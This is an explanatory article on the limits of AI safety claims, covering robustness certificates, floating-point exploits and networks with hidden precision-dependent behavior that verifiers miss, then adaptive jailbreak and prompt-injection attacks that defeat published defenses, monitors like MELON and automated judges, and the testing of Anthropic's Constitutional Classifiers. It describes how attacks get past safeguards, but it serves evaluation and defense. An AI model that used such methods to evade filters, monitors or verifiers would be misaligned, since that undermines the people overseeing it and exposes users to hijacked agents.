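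Certificates can even help an attacker who wants to make small changes, because the attacker can skip searching within the certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that does this. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### The program can differ from the model

Many verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, treat a network as an exact calculation with real numbers. Computers normally run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

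Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that small floating-point errors can make a verifier's claims false. They took 32 certified images from each of two collections and adjusted the brightness until the verifier only just certified them. They ran the networks on five standard implementations of the same arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an image inside the certified region that the running program labeled differently. A fast but less precise implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

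The attacker in this experiment controls only the images, not the network. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their results don't measure how often ordinary certificates fail. But they warn that a developer who verifies a radius of 0.1 and claims only 0.09999 still has no guarantee, because the numerical error may be much larger for some networks.

An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers whose hidden behavior appears only under particular arithmetic. One scored 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Another, running on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten with the same software.

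They then gave these networks to ten verifier set-ups. All ten missed the behavior that depended on precision and at least one of the behaviors that depended on the order of operations. This is a serious problem for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to vet it.

Szász and colleagues offer no fix. They expect that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, since covering every possible environment would be impractical. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's results hold for, even when the verifier accounts for rounding. A complete safety claim should include these details in its description of the system.

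### A proof about Wi-Fi

Security researchers had already seen a proof fail to cover what happened in practice. When the KRACK attacks became public in 2017, the WPA2 protocol protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both have the right credentials and gives them a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that the handshake confirms both sides' identities.

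The proofs did not model key installation, the step when the phone starts using the key. The standard allowed a phone to install the same key again if a handshake message arrived twice. Each reinstallation reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. An attacker within radio range could force a reinstallation and then decrypt the phone's traffic.

Both proved properties still held, because the attacks never revealed the key or let anyone impersonate either side in the handshake. The flaw was in the standard, so even a correct implementation was likely to be vulnerable. A researcher found it while rereading one system's code and wondering what would happen if a particular function ran twice.

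*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks, along with a security argument for the patched protocol. Formal methods could model key installation once researchers knew to include it.

### Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world

Some researchers want proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical systems provide three components:

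- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favor of this approach, proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

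A world model can include much of what a robustness certificate leaves out. For an AI system that translates software between programming languages, Dalrymple and colleagues include the threat model in the world model, as a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that description. By their formula, if the world model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and n at 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

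Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about starting conditions would be very hard. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but likens one proposal involving biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the proving. That would make verification easier, but it wouldn't show that the world model is right.

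*Towards Safe World Models* adds that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which agents would refine their world models as they act, while building simplified versions that software can verify and whose error it can measure.

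Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimizes for the substitute may satisfy it and still cause harm.

### Does listing the premises help?

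Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". Regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions, as they can in other safety-critical industries. The record of robustness certificates gives this reply mixed support.

A certificate states its radius and its measure of distance, so a careful reader can see that it doesn't cover attackers who make larger changes. The attacks by Ghiasi and colleagues are dangerous mainly to people who treat a certificate as evidence that the label is correct.

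For the altered digits, listing the premises helped but wasn't enough. The limit of 0.4 was public and exact, so Tramèr and colleagues could test it. But someone had to look at the images to find out that a change within that limit can turn one digit into another. A premise can look reasonable until someone works out what it permits, so a regulator reviewing a specification of harm would have to do similar work.

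A proof of robustness lists the premises built into its model, but the assumption that the deployed program behaves like the model lies outside the proof and can go unstated. Floating-point errors can break this assumption, and Jia and Rinard found that earlier research on verifying networks had rarely discussed them. The WPA2 proofs similarly left out key installation.

In addition to the list, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. Monitoring would probably catch a classifier whose accuracy had fallen from 98% to 0.11%, but it would be much less likely to catch one of Jia and Rinard's images, which produces a single wrong label and looks almost identical to an image that the verifier has certified.

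## What do jailbreak and prompt-injection tests assume about the attacker?

Proofs of robustness are hard to extend to large language models, which are far bigger than most of the classifiers that researchers have certified. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that the usual measures of distance don't capture what a text means. Developers therefore support most of their safety claims by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks work.

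These tests mainly cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them, usually at the user's expense. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools to send messages, change files or run programs.

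Testers can calculate an attack success rate over attempts or over targets. If an attacker succeeds against every target, but only on the fiftieth try, the rate is 2% by attempt and 100% by target.

### Twelve defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software with a small budget.

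Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and put many more resources into them. They used four methods: gradient search; reinforcement learning, in which one language model learns from scores how to attack another; evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts; and a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know which defenses, if any, were in place.

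| Kind of defense | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model on the user's task or tell it to refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%, from as low as 1% with fixed attacks; RPO: 98% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign: 96%, from 2%; Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tried |
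| Filtering | A separate detector blocks suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check shows whether the input has taken over the model | Data Sentinel: every case tried; MELON: 95% |

These percentages come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Some also depend on the underlying model. The search beat Spotlighting on 99% of tasks with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 47% with one running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have closed the gap, though they didn't test this.

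MELON relies on the attacker not knowing its design. It runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Secrecy helped a little, but the search usually succeeded without knowing the design. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it got past MELON on 76% of tasks with no information about the defense and on 95% with full knowledge of the design.

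In 29 scenarios that both human contestants and the search software attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the software succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favors the people somewhat, because it pools up to several hundred contestants and compares them with a single run of the search. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who tests only with software may miss attacks that somebody in a large crowd would find.

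### Attacks chosen beforehand

A fixed list of attacks can reveal little, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. Nasr and colleagues ran a standard attack from AgentDojo, a widely used test in which a simulated assistant handles email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks. Anyone could therefore have added a useless defense to this model, run the standard attack and truthfully reported a success rate of 0%.

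US government testers had found much the same thing in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, describes their tests of prompt injection against agents, which it calls "agent hijacking". The testers chose Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, they then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

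The testers developed the attacks on one sample of the user's tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% didn't come from fitting the attacks to known test questions. The attacks also worked in the three AgentDojo environments that the testers hadn't used to develop them. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the office or shop that uses an agent.

A defense that does well on several fixed tests can still have the same problem. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) present a "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites tool outputs to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. Their abstract reports perfect security on four public benchmarks, but the detailed results show attack success rates of 0% on two, 0.3% or less on another and 16% on the fourth. They say the fourth benchmark counts some harmless actions as successful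 attacks.

They then attacked the sanitizer themselves on a set of AgentDojo workplace-chat tasks. AgentDojo's own attacks never succeeded. More deceptive attacks, written in advance, raised the total success rate to 12.5%, and an automated attacker that knew the defense and learned from its feedback raised it to 30%. The rate for PromptArmor, a rival defense, rose from a published 0.47% to 75.5%. The sanitizer seems to be the better defense, but the fixed tests showed little difference between the two.

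A low attack success rate can also be an accident of how the test was built. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on pages with deceptive pop-ups that tried to get a web agent to sign in, grant a permission or download a file. Most of the defenses did almost nothing even before the attacker adapted. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, seemed to be an exception. With SnapGuard, the attack succeeded 15.9% of the time on one type of agent, compared with 89.3% with no defense.

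Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from an image-complexity check that happened to react to plain borders in the screenshots. An attacker who knew how SnapGuard worked and could try ten versions of a page succeeded 80.6% of the time. Across all the defenses, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The agents ran on a fairly small model, so the average may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

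### One attempt

Many tests, including AgentDojo, give each attack a single try. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that fails now may succeed a minute later. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that blocks 99% of attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can easily make a hundred.

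Real success rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts, as the published results in the table show. The government result is an average over five harmful tasks. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026.

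| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, government test | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

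The gap is probably mainly because targets differ. CAISI found that some of its five tasks succeeded far more often than 57% of the time and others far less. Let pᵢ be the success rate of a single try on target i. The average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all targets can't exceed the formula's value at the average pᵢ, and it can be much lower. In the extreme case, one target in a hundred gives way every time and the rest never do. A single try then succeeds 1% of the time on average, and after a hundred tries the average is still 1%, not the 63% that the formula gives for the average pᵢ.

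A single-attempt success rate can't distinguish those two situations, but they call for different responses from a developer. If every target has a 1% chance of failing on each try, limiting the number of tries will help a lot. If one target in a hundred always fails, limiting tries does nothing, and the developer needs to find out what is wrong with that target.

An attacker who learns from failure can also do better than the formula predicts. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack Data Sentinel, nearly all of its early attempts failed, but it then found a few that partly worked and improved quickly from there. An estimate based on the first few attempts would have been far too low. But someone who plants an injection in an email may never learn whether it worked, and the operator of a chat service can close an account after a run of suspicious requests. The number of attempts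 a test should assume therefore depends on the product.

Reporting by number of attempts also shows how much a result depends on the setting, which a single success rate for Opus 4.6 would mostly hide. The attack that succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of first attempts at a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. At the graphical interface, Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

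Later models have done much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. But this result doesn't fully support the headline. If the scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios about one time in twenty. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

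Contests give attackers plenty of attempts, but the resulting success rates are hard to interpret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, and the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end of the contest.

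Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to attacks of this kind, because contestants could see more of the agent's conversation than most real attackers could. But the rates average over everyone who entered, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A skilled attacker would presumably do better than average, so the rate isn't an upper bound for skilled attackers.

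In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the Spotlighting defense (43.7%) than with no defense (28.8%). Contestants chose which challenges to try and how often, so the two groups of submissions could have differed in skill and effort. Spotlighting therefore may not have made the model weaker.

### One turn, in one language

An attacker who retries a request starts over each time, while in a multi-turn attack each message builds on the model's last answer. For example, a user can ask harmless questions first and gradually move toward the harmful one. Testing each request separately gives little evidence of how a model would respond to this kind of attack.

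In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, each attacker placed one piece of text in one source, and the agent then responded once, using tools as often as it needed. The study didn't cover attackers who adjust to the agent's response. That setup is a fair model of a single malicious email, but it is less suitable for an agent that browses the web, where the attacker may control several pages in a row. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, two of the three types of attack required the agent to follow a pop-up to another page and take a further action there.

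Single-turn and multi-turn tests can show different changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer running only the single-turn test would have missed the improvement and the two declines in longer conversations.

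Tests leave out the attacker's choice of language even more often. Gaikwad found that a model that refuses every harmful request in English may answer some of them in other languages. An attacker doesn't have to speak those languages, since translation software is free. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran tried several languages without special instructions to do so.

Translating the harmful requests won't fully solve this, because the answers also have to be scored. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of the automatic judges that researchers use for scoring, and both available test sets were only in English. We don't know how often the judges make mistakes in Swahili or Bengali, so a low attack success rate in those languages could mean that the model refused or that the judge failed to flag a harmful answer.

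### Who decides that an attack worked?

Somebody has to decide whether a model's answer to a jailbreak attempt was harmful enough to count as a success, whereas an image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label. Early studies often counted any response that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase, even if it was rambling and useless. Most researchers now use a language model or a specially trained classifier to judge the answers.

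The six judges in Mu's comparison measure slightly different things. JailbreakRadar can count an indirect or incomplete answer as a success if it is relevant and adds something to the request. StrongReject scores how specific and convincing the answer is. JailMeter requires a reasonably complete answer. JADES breaks the harmful question into parts and scores each one. Mu ran all six on 730 answers that people had already labeled.

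JADES agreed with the people most often, on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. Its false positive rates, meaning the shares of failed attacks it counted as successes, were 5.8% and 3.9%. If the 5.8% rate carried over to a new test, JADES would report a success rate of about 6% for a model that no attack had beaten. JADES alone is therefore not accurate enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, though people could check the answers it flags.

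JailbreakBench's judge did worse. On 330 answers that all went beyond a plain refusal, it agreed with human raters 85.5% of the time. But most of those answers were failed attacks, and the raters considered 35% of the answers it labeled successes to be failures.

Mu's ranking should be treated with some caution. The two test sets come from the developers of JADES and JailMeter respectively, and people who design a judge may label answers using the same idea of success. JADES did do better on both sets, though, including JailMeter's. The human labels are also imperfect. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is harmful, and that some test sets count copying protected text as a failure even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it.

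An attacker can also fool the judge instead of the model. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their learning attacker raised its score without really defeating the defense. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand, since they might otherwise have reported a success rate that was too high.

Prompt injection looks easier to score because software can check whether the agent sent the email or downloaded the file, but the test's designer still has to choose which step counts as success. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page, whether it did anything there, and whether it completed the harmful action. With SnapGuard protecting an agent that works from screenshots, the fixed attack scored 77%, 0% and 24% on these measures. The third figure can be higher than the second because it includes downloads that start without any second page.

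Mistakes in a test can make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench, one of their four benchmarks, always put the attacker's tools in the small set the agent had to choose from and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose freely from the full set, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. In the contest with 464 participants, people could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In all but a few scenarios, an attack also counted as a success only if the agent's final message gave the user no sign of it. An agent that did the harm and then mentioned it usually counted as having resisted, which is reasonable if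 the user can undo the damage but much less so if money has been lost for good.

### Does every defense fail against an unlimited attacker?

Defenders sometimes object that these tests are unfair because an attacker with enough time and money will get past any defense. Schwinn and colleagues partly agree. They regard an unconstrained attacker as a sanity check more than a realistic threat model, and they want researchers to include the attacker's effort among their assumptions.

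Some defenses, however, don't depend on the attacker giving up. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so nothing in that material can add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. But many tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do. The published results for CaMeL, one such design, show no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 54% of ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an agent without a defense, and it completed 83%.

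For other defenses, a weak filter can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues say that the filters they defeated can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and most people who try a jailbreak they found online won't spend days improving it. The developer can accurately describe this benefit by reporting how much effort an attack needed. The table reports this for the search attack on an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used at most 800 queries per task.

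| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed to get past PIGuard. Still, software can easily send 46 queries. Spotlighting added almost no protection. PIGuard added more, but it also stopped the agent from doing nearly half of the work it could otherwise do.

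A developer can make almost any attack success rate look good by blocking enough ordinary use. On one benchmark that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used, a detector stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 52% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages, which lowered the attack success rate against one type of agent from 87% to zero. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 77% of similar pages with harmless pop-ups.

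Effort is also hard to measure because attackers can share their work. It took 46 queries to find the attack, but the next person can simply copy it. When Zhang and colleagues tested pages tuned against one agent, unchanged, on two others with the same defenses, the pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average. In the contest with 13 models, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A claim that an attack takes a skilled person a week may therefore hold only until that person publishes the attack, and it may already be out of date for a weaker model.

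## How far did the claims for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers hold?

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published a series of tests of one jailbreak defense, Constitutional Classifiers, including unfavorable results. The defense is a set of filters around a language model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote many requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples to resemble known jailbreaks, and used them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and stops it if it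 seems likely to turn out harmful.

### What the first claim covered

Sharma and colleagues reported that testers had spent over 3,000 hours attacking a model with these classifiers and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which they define as a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to a novice, but it may be enough for an expert who is missing one fact.

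Anthropic invited 405 people to take part, and 183 were active. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Software compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. None of the testers' 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no tester got more than six answers, even counting all of that tester's reports together. The figure of 3,000 hours was conservative, since the best estimate was 4,720.

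However, the system that withstood this testing was impractical because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts instead of giving it to the human testers. It blocked over 95% of those prompts, compared with 14% for the same model without the filters. The paper's abstract reports both the 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38-point increase, and a hurried reader could easily assume that they describe the same system.

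Sharma and colleagues also set aside one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A software error had let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably blamed the surrounding software, not the classifier. But an attacker can exploit a failure in either, so a safety claim about the whole system has to count such errors.

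### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

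The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, an effort similar to that in the first test. Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them. Both points are fair, though a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

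### What zero successes can support

The public result was less of a surprise than it may seem. Suppose that a share q of some pool of testers would find a universal jailbreak if they took part. If n people drawn at random from that pool take part, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

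With 183 testers and no successes, the bound is about 1.6%, so the first test couldn't rule out that about one in 60 such testers would succeed. In the public challenge, the share who succeeded was 0.3% if we count only the jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, or 1.2% if we count everyone who answered all eight questions, and both are below the bound. If the true share in the first pool had been 0.3%, a test with 183 people would have found no successes 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions, the participants and possibly the filters differed.

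Hours should not be substituted for n, because hours spent by the same person are not independent trials. They do matter as a measure of how hard each person tried. The first test averaged about 26 hours per active tester. Anthropic later estimated that each of the four people who completed the public challenge had needed at least 33 hours.

The bound also applies only to people from the same pool, so it doesn't cover a government laboratory or a later group that has read about earlier attacks. Even a tiny q is little reassurance when people can share what they find. If 0.3% of skilled people can find a universal jailbreak and 1,000 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

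### The attackers Anthropic meant to stop

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on as part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says these protections are meant to guard against individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. At first the deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons, while the public challenge had been about chemical ones. Anthropic's announcement also said the measures did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

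Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the assumptions. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and is after the kinds of weapon the classifiers cover. It says its protection is weaker against people who need only a little help or who take a different approach. It also warns that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those tested earlier and tuned to refuse less, so they might be easier to break. These disclosures are unusually candid, but Anthropic kept the details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging misuse, so outsiders can't check whether the assumptions fit those models.

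Anthropic declined to set a numerical limit on the risk, because nobody has the statistics to support one. It did make one checkable forecast, that publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". The forecast depends on fast repairs. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, although deploying a new classifier could take days.

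Whether jailbreaks are available rarely enough depends on how the attacker uses the model. If one works on one day in every five to ten, a 60-day project would include six to twelve days with a working jailbreak. That would seriously hinder somebody who needs advice every time an experiment fails, but would be much less of a problem for somebody who can ask dozens of questions in a day and work from the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might get a plan quickly and carry it out without the model. It considers sustained help much more useful, but says it cannot be confident about how likely the quicker route is.

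Sharma and colleagues had illustrated the same idea with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. However, the model treats the steps as independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it makes them succeed together. The model should be treated only as an illustration, which is how Sharma and colleagues describe it.

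### Four designs and a footnote

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of four successive designs. Their version of the original design checked answers without the questions, so an answer in coded language could look harmless. The newer designs check each answer together with its question. To save money, the last two run a cheap first check on all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier.

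Paid testers tried to jailbreak each design using eight weapons-related questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
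| Answers judged with their questions | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from about 0.019 per thousand attempts for the first design to 0.009 for the next two and 0.005 for the final one. These rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the first two designs were equally hard to break, the second would have two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. In a similar comparison between the first and final designs, the probability is about 15%.

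Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result at least that good would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The newer approach is therefore probably harder to break, but these data aren't enough to rank the three versions. The calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats attempts as independent when one person may make thousands of them. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward to $35,000.

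The final version withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. The bounty program for the two-stage version had also produced none, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. This shows the limit of the 3/n bound in practice, since the result for bounty participants did not hold for a more capable group.

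In its public summary, Anthropic says that the final system has "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" and doesn't mention the footnote. The footnote concerns an earlier version, so the statement isn't false. But that earlier version survived 569,000 attempts by paid testers and then failed against outside experts, which makes the final version's survival of 198,000 attempts less impressive. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

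### Is a jailbroken model less capable?

Anthropic's case for its safeguards had a second line of support. Many jailbreaks work by disguising the request or the answer, and the disguise can make the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and calculate it as

> 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

If the tax is high, an attacker who gets past the filters may still not get useful help.

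Anthropic had some evidence for this in 2025. Its safeguards report describes a trial in which 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience wrote plans for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had a protected model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did no better than the group with internet search, despite having an extra day to make up for technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would have the same effect.

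Cunningham and colleagues found that jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much less capable, though the size of the drop varied by attack. Its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. They worried that attackers could find methods that reduced its performance less.

By May 2026, the accuracy loss from jailbreaking had mostly disappeared for Anthropic's strongest model on question-and-answer tests. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five multiple-choice science tests. They tried ten ways of prompting for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. Opus lost about 25% on a DNA cloning test and an average of about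 3.5% on the other four.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance when jailbroken partly because they are better at decoding disguised text. The percentage lost can also obscure how capable the model remains, which is what matters to an attacker. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak. The most worrying result came from an automated attack that got at least 92% of 25 harmful biology requests past the deployed classifier and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

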